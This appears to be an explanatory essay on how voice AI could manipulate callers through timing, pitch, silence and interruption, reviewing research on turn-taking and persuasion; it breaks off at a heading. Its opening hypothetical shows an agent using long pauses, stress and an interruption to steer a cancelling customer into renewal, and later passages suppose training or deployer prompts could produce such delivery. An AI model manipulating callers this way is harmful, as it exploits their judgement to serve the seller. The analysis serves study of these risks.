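# Timing, tone and turn-taking as means of manipulation by voice AI

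## What a speaking machine controls besides its words

Voice AI is software that holds a spoken conversation with a person. It answers customer-service lines, takes restaurant bookings, tutors language learners and gives a voice to general assistants such as ChatGPT. Like any speaker, it has a delivery, which is everything in its speech apart from the words: the pitch, the loudness, the speed, the silences, how soon an answer comes and whether one party talks over the other. Salespeople and preachers have long worked on their delivery, but a voice system can keep to one chosen delivery across millions of calls. It is only partly known how far this changes what people believe, whom they trust and what they agree to.

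Suppose a woman rings her internet provider and a voice agent takes the call. She says, "I'd like to cancel, please." The agent answers, "I can do that. You would lose the half-price rate." She says, "Right, I suppose I could think about it," the agent asks, "Shall I renew it for a year?" and she says, "Okay." On paper the agent has accepted her request, told her one relevant fact and asked one question. A supervisor reading the transcript would find little to object to. The recording might hold a good deal more:

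| Place in the call | What a listener hears | Name for it |
|---|---|---|
| After "cancel, please" | 1.5 seconds of silence before the agent answers | Reply gap |
| "I can do that" | A low, quiet, slow voice | Prosody |
| Before "You would lose" | 0.8 seconds of silence, then heavy stress on "lose" | Pause, then prosody |
| During "I suppose I could" | A soft "mhmm" from the agent | Backchannel |
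| During "think about it" | The agent's question, louder and higher, before she has finished | Interruption |
| After "for a year?" | 1.2 seconds of silence before her "Okay" | Reply gap |

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, speed, rhythm and stress of speech. Turn-taking is how speakers in a conversation settle who talks and when. A reply gap is the time between the end of one speaker's turn and the start of the next speaker's. A pause is a silence inside one speaker's turn, or one that a speaker leaves on purpose before going on. To interrupt is to start speaking before the other speaker has finished, in order to take the turn. A backchannel is a short sound, such as "mhmm", that shows attention without taking the turn.

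The agent could have used the same words but replied quickly, kept an even pitch and let the woman finish. Researchers could give some callers that version and others the original. This would be a matched-words test, which keeps the wording constant and changes only the delivery. They might measure compliance, which means doing what a speaker asks, whether or not one's beliefs have changed. The woman said "Okay", but she may still think she ought to cancel.

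### How people time their turns

A silence of 1.5 seconds means little without a norm to compare it with. The standard account of turn-taking is *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), in which the sociologists Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson used tape recordings to work out how people talk one at a time with no chairman and no agreed order. A turn consists of units, which can be sentences, clauses, phrases or single words. Listeners can tell roughly where a unit is heading, so they can predict when it might end. At that point the turn may pass to someone else, under rules that apply in a fixed order. If the speaker has picked someone, for instance by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to talk next. If the speaker has picked nobody, anyone may start, and the first to do so gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker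 may carry on, and the rules apply again at the next possible ending.

These rules determine who is responsible for a silence. After a question, it is the person who has to answer. No one in particular is responsible after a statement, and if the same speaker resumes, what began as a gap becomes a pause, as Sacks and colleagues point out in a footnote. In the example, "You would lose the half-price rate" presses the caller only lightly to respond, while "Shall I renew it for a year?" makes her responsible for any silence that follows.

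Critics have since objected that talk is messier than this, counting some overlap at about 40 per cent of changes of speaker and a seamless handover at fewer than one in a hundred. Levinson and Torreira (2015) responded in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* with data from 348 English telephone conversations, about 38 hours of talk. One person alone was speaking for 77 per cent of the time and both at once for 3.8 per cent; the rest was silence. When one turn ran into the next, the overlap most often lasted about a tenth of a second. Of 200 overlaps they examined, 73 per cent involved a backchannel or a brief word of agreement. Overlap is common, but most of it is not an attempt to take the turn from someone in mid-sentence.

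The best-known figures on reply gaps come from Tanya Stivers and colleagues, who timed answers to yes-no questions in video recordings of conversation in ten languages. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), they report that speakers of all ten avoided overlap and kept silences short, and that each language's average fell within about a quarter of a second of the overall mean. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a later review, gives that mean as 208 milliseconds. Japanese speakers were the fastest, averaging 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 468, while English speakers averaged 236. An answer that starts before the question ends counts as a negative gap, so an average can be close to zero. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* quotes an overall median of 100 milliseconds, which is lower than the mean because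 a minority of answers come late.

The "normal" gap depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. Stivers and colleagues treated a nod or an audible intake of breath as the start of an answer, which shortens their figures. Older studies of English give averages between 410 and 480 milliseconds. *Human turn-taking development*, a review of how children learn to take turns, cites an average of only 59 milliseconds across 24 languages. *Expanded transition spaces* reports 750 milliseconds for 62 question-and-answer pairs in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, but warns against direct comparison because the methods differed. A fifth of a second is therefore only a rough rule of thumb. A voice agent with a fixed gap of 300 milliseconds might seem prompt to a Danish caller and slow to a Japanese one.

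People cannot reach such speeds by waiting for silence before thinking of a reply. Levinson and Torreira estimate that preparing even a single word takes 600 milliseconds or more, so listeners must be planning their answers while the other person is still talking. This is why a late answer carries meaning. In one call they cite, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and supplies "Probably not" himself. Across recorded conversations, gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome replies. A person who answers late is most likely having some difficulty with the answer, whereas a machine may be late because its server is slow or because somebody set the delay.

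### Where a machine's timing comes from

For most of their history, voice agents were cascaded systems, which chain speech recognition, a text model and a speech synthesiser. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes older pipelines in which a detector monitors the loudness of incoming sound and marks the caller's turn as over once she has been quiet for about 300 milliseconds. The system then converts her speech to text, composes an answer and reads it aloud. The gap before the reply is the detector's wait plus the time these steps take, and the wait alone is longer than the average gap in human conversation. These systems also rely on reacting to silence, which people mostly don't do when taking turns.

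In a cascaded system, prosody enters only at the end, when the synthesiser turns finished text into sound, and transcription has already removed much of what the caller's own voice conveyed. The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascaded system, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) calls its responses "slow and stilted". Careful engineering can hide many of these limitations. Google tuned Duplex, another cascaded system, for spontaneous-sounding timing, and in a 2018 demonstration it booked haircuts and restaurant tables by telephone. In 2021 the Chinese company Ant Group described a similar pipeline that it was using for real outbound calls.

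A turn-based audio model replaces the chain with one model that takes in sound and produces sound. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way. The model controls its own prosody, and because it receives the caller's voice directly, it can respond to her tone as well as her words. But silence still determines when it speaks. OpenAI concedes that the model could mistake a short pause for thought, or a noise in the room, for the end of a turn and interrupt. The caller could not have known that these interruptions were accidental.

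A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time and continuously determines whether to talk. Moshi, an open research model from 2024, for example, cuts sound into 80-millisecond frames and encodes each as eight tokens, the numbered units that a language model processes and predicts. At every step, it takes in the latest frame of the caller's speech and predicts the next frame of its own, which may contain part of a word, part of an "mhmm", or silence. A running text track alongside the audio helps keep the words coherent. These predictions determine when the model speaks, waits or interrupts, and no separate component detects when the caller has finished.

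These designs are becoming harder to tell apart. In *DuplexCascade*, Yang, Fujita and Sudo (2026) removed the silence detector from a cascaded system, split the conversation into very short "micro-turns" and gave the text model special control tokens for coordinating its turns. The system could then take turns much as a full-duplex model does. Most entries in a 2026 research competition still used full or partial cascades, which *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) attributes to their being modular and easy to control.

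### GPT-Live

OpenAI brought the full-duplex design to a mass audience on 8 July 2026, when it rebuilt ChatGPT Voice around two models called GPT-Live. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the larger model, GPT-Live-1, is the default for paying users, and GPT-Live-1 mini is the default for everyone else. The card also reports that testers probed both for scams and manipulation before release. OpenAI says the model chooses "many times per second" whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on a tool. It says "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is talking, and stays quiet when the user stops to think. Such a model can therefore produce or withhold every item in the table above from moment to moment.

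GPT-Live passes harder questions to a text model, GPT-5.5 at launch, and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. The DeepLearning.AI article *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes this arrangement. Because the substance of an answer can come from one model and its delivery from another, a listener who takes easy, fluent speech as a sign of knowledge may be judging a model that didn't work out the answer.

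OpenAI reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. Dictation only turns speech into text, so the number who hold spoken conversations may be lower. Other companies' phone lines add to the audience. On 10 September 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers, with support for telephone calls. The voice layer costs five cents a minute, or three dollars an hour, and the text model behind it costs extra. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists early users including Yelp, whose agent answers calls about reservations and food orders, and Speak, a language-tutoring company that found almost 80 per cent fewer interruptions of its learners than with earlier turn-based systems.

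Lu and colleagues count more than a dozen systems launched as "full-duplex" in the two years after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024, and complain that the term covers very different abilities. *Instruct-FD* (2026), a paper on whether voice systems follow instructions about turn-taking, lists Google's Gemini Live and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime among commercial products, and Moshi, Freeze-Omni and MiniCPM-Duplex among open models. It classes GPT-Realtime as cascaded even though that model takes in and produces speech directly, which suggests that people still use these labels loosely.

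### Persuasion, manipulation and tone of voice

To judge whether the agent in the example manipulates its caller or merely persuades her, we need a definition of manipulation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" broadly, for influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for the rational kind, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Both papers point towards a working definition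 of manipulation as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving reasons the person can inspect. Manipulation need not lead to a bad outcome. If an agent manoeuvres a caller into a contract that happens to suit her, El-Sayed and colleagues would still consider the process harmful.

Much of this rests on a philosophical account by Daniel Susser and colleagues (2019), who define manipulation as intentional and covert influence on someone's decisions, through "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Covertness is an awkward condition to apply to a voice, because a caller can hear a silence of 1.5 seconds but not the reason for it. Another philosopher, Michael Klenk, argued in 2022 that manipulation need not be covert at all. Delivery seems to support his view, since a salesman's heavy silence can plausibly put pressure on a customer who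 knows exactly what it is for. Intention is also an awkward condition, because a trained model might time its replies in a way that sells without anyone having meant it to. El-Sayed and colleagues leave intention out of their definition of manipulative outputs and ask what the output is likely to do to people and by what means, which seems a more usable test for machine speech.

A falling pitch is not a reason to keep an internet contract, so on a strict reading any effect it has on the decision bypasses judgement. But nobody can speak without some pitch, speed and delay before replying, and even a monotone or a fixed half-second wait is a form of delivery. If all influence through delivery counted as manipulation, all effective speech would be manipulative and the word would be too broad to be useful.

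Delivery often helps people judge what they hear. Levinson and Torreira describe an experiment in which listeners searched for objects on a screen and used the stress in an instruction ("the GREEN ball" as against "the green BALL") to anticipate which one the speaker meant. Reading contract terms slowly makes them easier to follow, and hesitation can be honest evidence that a speaker is unsure. Delivery is more worrying when a signal doesn't match what it normally indicates. If a synthetic voice hesitates over something about which the model has no uncertainty, that comes close to misrepresenting information. Uneven treatment of the caller's options is another warning sign. The agent in the example was slow to accept a cancellation but offered a renewal so quickly that it spoke over the caller's request for time, and nothing about the contract explains the difference.

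These signs will not be enough to classify every case. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice because so much real influence mixes the two. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. A warm voice reading out true facts may be a similar mixture. Their paper covers only text, but it lists prosody among the features that make a machine seem human and notes that listeners tend to find louder speech more persuasive.

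### Who chose the delivery

Responsibility for a system's vocal delivery depends on where that delivery came from. Designers chose some of it. OpenAI remastered ChatGPT's nine voices for GPT-Live, and it presents the model's "mhmm" as a way to show users that the model is following. Such choices are easy to find in a cascaded system because the length of silence that ends a turn is an explicit setting.

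Other features of delivery come from training, and developers may not have asked for them. Lu and colleagues found that full-duplex systems with nearly identical designs can handle different kinds of interaction when their training recordings differ. Moshi's developers, for instance, used Fisher, a collection of telephone conversations, to teach it full-duplex behaviour. A model trained on successful sales calls would presumably learn how successful sellers use silence. Rewards could have a similar effect. OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with its predecessor in conversations of five to ten minutes, and measured how pleasant they found it and how well the conversation flowed. OpenAI describes this as evaluation, not training. If a developer did reward a model for such ratings, for minutes of conversation or for contracts renewed, training would strengthen any pitch or pause that happened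 to raise the score, even if no engineer could name it. This pattern is familiar in text, where El-Sayed and colleagues note that training on human feedback can teach models to project false confidence and tell people what they want to hear. Applying their point to delivery is an inference, though a small one.

A deployer, the business that puts the model on its phone line, can also ask for a particular delivery. OpenAI lets developers shape GPT-Live-1's tone, pace and conversational style through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the caller does not normally see. A clinic might ask for a slow, calm voice, and a subscription company might ask for one that sounds disappointed when people cancel. An investigator could demand to see that prompt, but a habit that emerged in training may not be written down anywhere, and she would have to find it by listening to many calls.

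## Laboratory experiments on pitch, loudness and speed

Since the 1970s, psychologists have altered the speed, pitch or loudness of recordings of human speakers, played them to listeners, and asked the listeners afterwards what they thought. Most of these studies use the same words for every group, so any difference between groups should come from delivery. The effects are mostly small. The same change of voice can also persuade one listener and put off another, so much of the later research is about when and why a voice persuades.

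### Speech rate

The best-known claim in this field is that fast talkers are persuasive. It goes back to *Speed of Speech and Persuasion* (1976), in which Norman Miller, Geoffrey Maruyama and colleagues played people an argument against caffeine at either 195 or 102 words a minute. Listeners found the faster speaker more credible and were more inclined to agree.

Fast speech might persuade because it makes the speaker seem credible, as if she knows her subject, or because a listener who is busy keeping up has no time to think of objections. Miller and colleagues found no evidence that speed disrupted counterarguing or changed how much people understood. According to Chaiken (1980), they concluded that listeners may simply have relied on how credible the speaker seemed. Chaiken likens this to an earlier theorist's "lazy organism", a listener who accepts a message because of its source without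 really taking in the arguments.

Fast speech does not always make a message more persuasive. *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages* (Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) lists studies in which it helped, others in which it hurt and several in which it made no difference. Part of the problem is how experimenters varied the speed. Miller and colleagues had a speaker talk faster or slower, and people who speed up on request may also change their pitch or volume. *Talking fast and changing attitudes* (Woodall and Burgoon, 1983) controlled for several methodological problems and found no support for the idea that speaking fast simply makes a speaker more credible.

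Stephen Smith and David Shaffer found one reason for the conflicting results. In 1991 they played students a speech arguing either for or against keeping the legal drinking age in the United States at 21. PsyBlog's *Talking Fast May Be A Sign Of Intelligence And Has Other Advantages* (2022) describes the experiment. Fast speech worked better on students who disagreed with the message, and slow speech worked better on those who already agreed. This fits the idea that fast speech hinders counterargument, since people who dislike a message tend to argue with it in their heads and have less chance to do so when it is spoken quickly. People who like the message may add supporting reasons of their own, which fast speech also hinders.

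In 1995 Smith and Shaffer compared speech at 180 and 220 words a minute, and also varied how much the topic mattered to listeners and whether the arguments were strong or weak. Comparing strong with weak arguments is a standard way to gauge how hard people are thinking, because argument strength should affect attentive listeners much more than inattentive ones. Fast speech reduced the effect of argument strength for listeners with either a moderate or a high stake in the topic. But it raised overall agreement only among those with a moderate stake, by making the speaker seem more credible. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and fast speech can reduce scrutiny of the arguments and increase the speaker's credibility in the same listener at once.

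Researchers had usually compared only two speeds. Guyer and colleagues tested seven, from 113 to 218 words a minute, across six experiments with 3,958 people in total. They changed the speed by computer without altering pitch or intonation. In one experiment, 332 Canadian undergraduates heard a woman argue for a scheme to cut students' tuition fees in return for part-time work at their university. Some heard strong arguments, such as smaller classes, and others heard weak ones, such as cosmetic improvements to the campus.

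| Speed (words a minute) | How confident she sounded (1 to 7) | Variation in attitudes due to argument quality |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 2.95 | 3% |
| 148 | 4.70 | 15% |
| 192 | 5.89 | 10% |
| 197 | 5.39 | 6% |

The right-hand column roughly measures how carefully the students were thinking. They thought least at the slowest speed, perhaps out of boredom, and most at 148 words a minute. The sharp fall in perceived confidence between the last two rows is odd, because five words a minute seems too small a change to matter so much. Still, the pooled data from all six experiments show the same general pattern, with perceived confidence rising, levelling off and then dropping. Guyer and colleagues also asked people how well they could follow the message. Their answers explained the curve in thinking better than the speaker's apparent confidence did.

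The evidence for this curve is suggestive at best. Some of the six experiments did not show it on their own, and even with nearly 4,000 people pooled, the main test only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.031). For the second experiment, with 313 students at a Spanish university, the researchers had registered in advance a prediction of a straight line. They also asked those students how likely they were to vote for the scheme, write an essay in its favour or recommend it to classmates. The curve was not significant for these intentions, which are closer to behaviour than attitude ratings are. Faster speech increased agreement overall in the Canadian experiment but not in the Spanish one.

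If the curve is real, it would help to explain the older disagreements. Miller and colleagues compared slow speech with brisk speech, and over that range a faster speaker sounds more confident and is easier to pay attention to. Smith and Shaffer's 1995 comparison ran from about normal speed up to speeds at which listeners begin to have trouble following.

Very fast speech is probably the clearest example in these experiments of delivery impairing judgement. It makes strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive, because listeners cannot examine either properly. Guyer and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research, that a speaker might present her own strong arguments at a moderate pace and rush through her opponent's. A voice agent could similarly rush through the terms for cancelling a contract. But the listeners in these experiments heard a recorded monologue, whereas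 a caller who cannot follow can ask the agent to slow down. It is unclear how often callers would do so, or whether they would notice that they had missed anything.

### Pitch, intonation and how hard the listener is thinking

Speaking quickly is one of several features that make a speaker sound confident. Joshua Guyer, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, explains that confident people also tend to speak louder and at a lower pitch, and to let their pitch fall at the end of a sentence. Guyer considers perceived confidence the voice's most important contribution to persuasion, but it can work in different ways depending on how much the listener thinks about the message.

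His research uses the elaboration likelihood model, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's theory of persuasion. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about a message, and people do more of it when they have both the motive and the ability. In experiments published in 2018, Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston raised or lowered the pitch of a recording by computer. They gave some listeners a quiet setting and a sense of personal responsibility for their answers. Other listeners had to hold an eight-digit number in memory, and the researchers told them that nobody was likely to read what they wrote.

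Both groups thought the lower voice sounded more confident. The distracted listeners used this as a shortcut and became more favourable to the proposal, although the thoughts they listed about it were no more positive. The lower voice biased the attentive listeners towards more favourable thoughts, which then shaped their attitudes, so concentrating harder didn't protect them. Someone who talks to a voice assistant while cooking is probably closer to the distracted group, and someone choosing a mortgage by telephone is probably closer to the attentive one.

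A confident voice can also make listeners trust their existing thoughts more. In a later experiment by Guyer and several colleagues, people read a text for or against compulsory final examinations and wrote down their reactions. They then heard the same text in either a low, fast voice, which sounded confident, or a high, slow one. The confident voice made attitudes more favourable when people's thoughts were favourable and more unfavourable when they were unfavourable. It changed how much people relied on their thoughts but left the thoughts themselves much the same. A persuader who uses a confident voice could therefore harden the opposition of someone who already dislikes the offer.

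SPSP's article describes similar results without a persuasive speaker. People's thoughts had more influence on their attitudes when they spoke those thoughts in a low voice, when each keystroke made a low tone, or when low-pitched music was playing. The pitch of a keyboard tone is not evidence about examinations, so this looks like a fairly pure case of influence that bypasses judgement. The claim is surprising and comes from one group of collaborators, so an independent replication would make it easier to believe.

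A speaker's voice can affect how carefully a listener thinks about a message when nothing else is making her more or less attentive. For example, a confident speaker may seem more worth listening to. Guyer and colleagues tested this in 2018 with strong and weak arguments for a policy under which students would work for their university in exchange for lower fees. Falling intonation, which sounds more confident, made the strong arguments more persuasive than rising intonation did, and the weak ones less persuasive. A seller who sounds sure of a poor offer might therefore do worse, if that confidence leads the customer to examine the offer more closely.

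Critics of the elaboration likelihood model say it is hard to falsify, and research on voices partly supports them. In one experiment, a confident voice made attentive listeners like a public speaking course but had no effect on their view of a photography course. The researchers reasonably explained that a good voice is evidence that a speaking course works, but is irrelevant to a photography course. In the pitch experiments, however, attentive listeners were swayed by a voice that had no such relevance. The model can accommodate both results because it predicts that bias is more likely when the arguments are open to interpretation, but a theory with this many routes to persuasion leaves a lot of room for explanation after the fact.

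Guyer and colleagues reduce the problem by setting the conditions of listening before they play the voice. Even so, part of the pooled data on speed contradicted the model. People who reported more motivation to listen were slightly worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, when under the model they should have been better. The theory also holds that attitudes formed through careful thought last longer and predict behaviour better. Persuasion research in general supports this, but as of 2021 nobody had tested it by comparing confident with unconfident voices.

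### Speakers who set out to persuade

Changing one vocal feature by computer shows what that feature can do, but real persuaders change several at once and may not choose the ones a researcher would. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) let ordinary people use whatever vocal tactics they liked. For the first experiment, 24 speakers each read a favourable review of a smart television aloud twice without changing the words, once normally and once to persuade a listener to buy it. Speakers entered a draw for a $50 gift card if a later listener to their persuasive reading was willing to buy the television. Each listener heard one recording.

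Van Zant and Berger ran four experiments of this kind. In the first two, the listeners rated the television. In the last two, the speakers reviewed a psychological task of guessing emotions from photographs of faces, and the listeners believed they might do the task themselves.

| Experiment | Speakers | Listeners | Outcome | Normal reading | Persuasive reading | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
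| 1 | 24 | 713 | Attitude to the television (1 to 7) | 5.01 | 5.17 | d = 0.15 |
| 2 | 49 | 1,104 | Attitude to the television (1 to 7) | 4.78 | 4.98 | d = 0.18 |
| 3 | 45 | 1,086 | Attitude to the task (1 to 7) | 4.51 | 4.86 | d = 0.28 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,313 | Chose the recommended task | 76% | 81% | Odds ratio 1.40 |

The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. With a *d* of 0.15, a randomly chosen listener from the persuasive group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The first result was also statistically borderline (p = 0.049). But the same effect appeared in all four experiments, and the samples were far larger than in earlier work. A 1980 study by Judith Hall, which also varied whether speakers were trying to persuade, found no effect but involved only 43 people.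 The listeners in the four experiments were online workers with an average age of about 35, so the usual complaint about student samples applies mainly to the speakers.

A persuasive voice can work even when listeners know that someone is trying to persuade them. In the first experiment, half the listeners read a notice that the manufacturer had paid for the review. In the second, half heard the speaker say she would like to convince them to buy the television. The warnings made people like the television less, by about 0.2 and 0.4 of a point, but the persuasive reading kept its advantage. In the third experiment, listeners rated how obvious it was that the speaker was trying to persuade them. The average rose from 4.18 for normal readings to 4.56 for persuasive ones. Van Zant and Berger conclude that listeners can detect the attempt. That is true on average, but a rise of 0.4 on a seven-point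 scale doesn't mean that most individuals could have identified what the speaker was doing.

The third experiment also compared delivery with wording. The speakers wrote their own reviews, and the researchers asked half of them to write persuasively. Listeners rated the task 4.65 after a persuasive text and 4.73 after an ordinary one, which was not a significant difference. Only the attempt to persuade through voice had any effect, although listeners noticed both kinds of attempt about equally readily.

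The experiment shows that ordinary speakers can improve a short pitch more easily by changing their voice than by trying to write it better. It does not establish that delivery matters more than argument. The persuasive writers were amateurs producing three to six sentences, and they had little room to improve on the comparison group, whose speakers were already writing about the good points of the task. The test of delivery was also more precise, because each speaker read the same text in both ways, while the test of wording compared different people's texts.

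Van Zant and Berger then measured the speakers' voices. Across the first three experiments, people who were trying to persuade spoke louder, faster and at a higher pitch, and varied their volume more. Only loudness and variation in loudness predicted what listeners thought. A further set of recordings, from 44 speakers, used clip-on microphones so that leaning towards the computer would not make a voice measure as louder. The persuasive readings were again louder and more varied in volume, but no faster. The average difference in loudness was very small, at one decibel.

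Loudness also explains less than the main finding suggests. When Van Zant and Berger controlled for the two volume measures, the effect of a persuasive reading on attitudes fell only from 0.10 to 0.09 in standardised units, so most of it must have come from something else in the voice. That was probably not pitch, since speakers raised theirs and it made no detectable difference to attitudes. This is hard to reconcile with Guyer's finding that a low pitch persuades, though a speaker who livens up her reading may sound quite different from a recording whose pitch a computer has raised.

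In each experiment, the persuasive readings made speakers sound more confident, and this statistically explained most or all of the effect on attitudes. The fourth experiment tested why confidence might matter. The persuasive readings also made speakers seem more likeable and knowledgeable, but neither impression helped to explain people's choices once the analysis included confidence. The impression that the speaker had really enjoyed the task did help. Listeners who found a speaker pushy were less likely to follow the recommendation. This evidence rests on correlations among the listeners' own ratings, and someone who already liked the idea of the task may have rated the speaker more favourably for that reason.

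The fourth experiment is the most relevant to compliance because it recorded a choice. Listeners decided which of two tasks to do for the rest of the study, and a persuasive reading raised the share who took the recommended one by five percentage points. However, they gave up nothing by taking it, and the alternative was a near-identical task with photographs of body posture. The recordings came from one man and one woman. The researchers selected them because their volume changed by a typical amount and little else in their voices did. Van Zant and Berger acknowledge that they might have picked two unusually effective speakers. A five-point gain in contract renewals would mean 50,000 extra renewals in a million calls, but a free choice between two short tasks is weak evidence that the effect would carry over.

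### Sounding sure and sounding honest

Listeners in the fourth experiment also rated the speakers' sincerity, which averaged 5.10 for the normal readings and 5.61 for the persuasive ones. The same two people read the same words both times and presumably had the same opinion of the task. The only real difference was that in the persuasive readings they were performing to win over a stranger, so accurate sincerity ratings would, if anything, have been lower for those readings.

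In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker...* (2021), Louise Goupil, Emmanuel Ponsot and colleagues randomly varied the pitch, loudness and duration of spoken words and asked people to judge how certain or how honest the speaker sounded. They then used the answers to work out which features affected each judgement. Both judgements depended on much the same pattern, which includes quicker speech and a falling pitch, regardless of the listener's native language. If people use the same vocal features to judge certainty and honesty, a speaker who merely sounds sure will tend to sound truthful as well.

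That experiment could not test whether the pattern tracks real honesty, because a computer produced the variations and no speaker was lying or telling the truth. There is better evidence that prosody tracks real certainty. When Brennan and Williams asked people trivia questions in a 1995 study, wrong answers ended with a rising pitch twice as often as with a falling one. Listeners who hear doubt in a rising answer are using a cue with some value, at least when the speaker isn't trying to control it. The cue can still mislead them if the speaker is a confident liar or is sincerely mistaken. In a synthetic voice, it has value only if the prosody varies with how likely the system's answers are to be right.

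## Studies of silence, reply speed and interruption

The experiments on pitch and speed used a recorded monologue, but research on timing needs at least two speakers. Some researchers run a matched-words test by editing a recorded conversation so that only the length of a silence changes. Others record people chatting or bargaining freely. This is closer to ordinary life, but timing then varies along with everything else the speakers do, so its effects are harder to isolate.

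### Quick and slow replies

People tend to distrust slow answers. For *Slow Lies* (2021), Ignazio Ziano and Deming Wang ran 14 experiments with 7,565 people in total, drawn from the public in the United States and Britain and from students in France. Participants read about, heard or watched someone answering a simple question, such as whether they liked a cake a friend had baked or had stolen money at work. The answer came either at once or after a delay, which was ten seconds in some versions. Participants judged the slower answers less sincere. They seemed to assume that the person had spent the time suppressing a true answer and making up another.

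The effect was smaller when the answer was unwelcome, such as admitting to disliking the cake, presumably because few people would invent that. It was also smaller when the question plainly required mental effort, or when the experimenters told participants to ignore the delay. Because the answers were scripted, the experiments did not test whether slow answers really are less honest. Listeners could wrongly suspect an innocent person who thinks before speaking, or believe a practised liar who answers at once.

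Quick replies can also make people feel closer. For *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation* (2022), Emma Templeton and colleagues recorded 322 ten-minute conversations between strangers and 65 between friends. Each person then watched the video and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt from moment to moment. Both strangers and friends felt more connected in conversations with shorter reply gaps, and within a conversation the gaps were shorter when people felt most connected. The other person's reply speed mattered most.

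People who are getting on well may answer sooner, so the researchers also edited some of the recordings to shorten or lengthen the gaps. Outside listeners heard more connection in the versions with short gaps, so timing alone can make two people sound closer to each other. The study doesn't show whether timing also makes the speakers themselves feel closer, because nobody altered the gaps in a live conversation.

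A fast reply gives some information about attention. In *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, coders rated how well people listened, and the better listeners tended to reply faster. The association was weak, at −0.14 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 roughly means a perfect one. People who asked more follow-up questions, which is hard to do without listening, replied no faster than others, although an earlier study by the same team had found that such people replied faster.

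### Silences that go on

One brief silence can make people uncomfortable. In *Disrupting the Flow*, Namkje Koudenburg, Tom Postmes and Ernestine Gordijn (2011) asked Dutch students to watch a video of a group conversation and imagine themselves as one of the speakers. In one version the conversation flowed, and the other had a single four-second silence. Students who saw the version with the silence felt more rejected and reported more negative emotions.

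A four-second silence may not be awkward everywhere. HuffPost's *Negotiating Your Salary?* mentions a comparison of bank executives in which the Japanese were silent for an average of five seconds in every minute of conversation and the Americans for less than one. The Dutch students also only imagined being in the group, and they reported how they felt, so the study doesn't show whether they would have agreed to anything to end the silence.

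Real conversations suggest that the effect of a long silence depends a good deal on the relationship between the speakers. In *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023) used the same recordings to study reply gaps of more than two seconds among 261 pairs of complete strangers and the 65 pairs of friends. Strangers felt less connected as they entered a long gap, and their sense of connection fell further as they left it. Friends felt more connected as they entered one, and they had more of these gaps. The shifts were small, around half a point on a 100-point scale.

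Three research assistants then watched 100 clips of long gaps without knowing which pairs were friends. They rated the strangers' gaps as more awkward, and the difference grew as the gaps got longer. Friends were more likely to be laughing during the gap, and strangers were more likely to change the subject after it. A caller and a company's voice agent are presumably closer to strangers, so a long silence on such a call will probably feel uncomfortable. A long silence may not feel uncomfortable to someone who has chatted with the same assistant every evening for a year.

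### Interruption

Sally Farley's *Attaining Status at the Expense of Likeability* (2008) found that people rated speakers who interrupted as higher in status but less likeable. Interrupting might therefore help someone who wants compliance more than friendship, though Farley's ratings could not show whether interrupters get what they want. Negotiation exercises can test this, because they end in an agreement that researchers can score.

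### Value created and value claimed

Suppose a job candidate and a recruiter have to settle the terms of a job. Curhan and Pentland, in *Thin Slices of Negotiation* (2007), used an exercise of this kind with eight terms, each worth a certain number of points to each side. Neither side could see the other's points. Two of the terms were the signing bonus, which was worth more to the candidate, and vacation, which was worth more to the recruiter. Three of the possible agreements on those two terms look like this:

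| Agreement | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total | Candidate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% bonus, 20 days' vacation | 2,800 | 2,800 | 5,600 | 50% |
| 10% bonus, 10 days' vacation | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 50% |
| 10% bonus, 20 days' vacation | 2,000 | 4,800 | 6,800 | 71% |

If they meet halfway on both terms, each gets 2,800 points. If the recruiter gives way on the bonus and the candidate gives way on vacation, each gets 4,000. The extra 2,400 points are value created, because both sides gain. Value claimed is the share of the total that one side takes. Under the last agreement in the table, the candidate claims 71 per cent and gets 2,000 points more than she would by meeting halfway. Of these, 1,200 come from a larger total and 800 come from the recruiter. A researcher who saw only her score could not tell how much came from each source.

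A voice agent would help a caller by finding a trade that benefits both sides, but not by unsettling her to get the larger share for itself. Most of the popular advice about silence is about getting a larger share.

### Silence and joint gains

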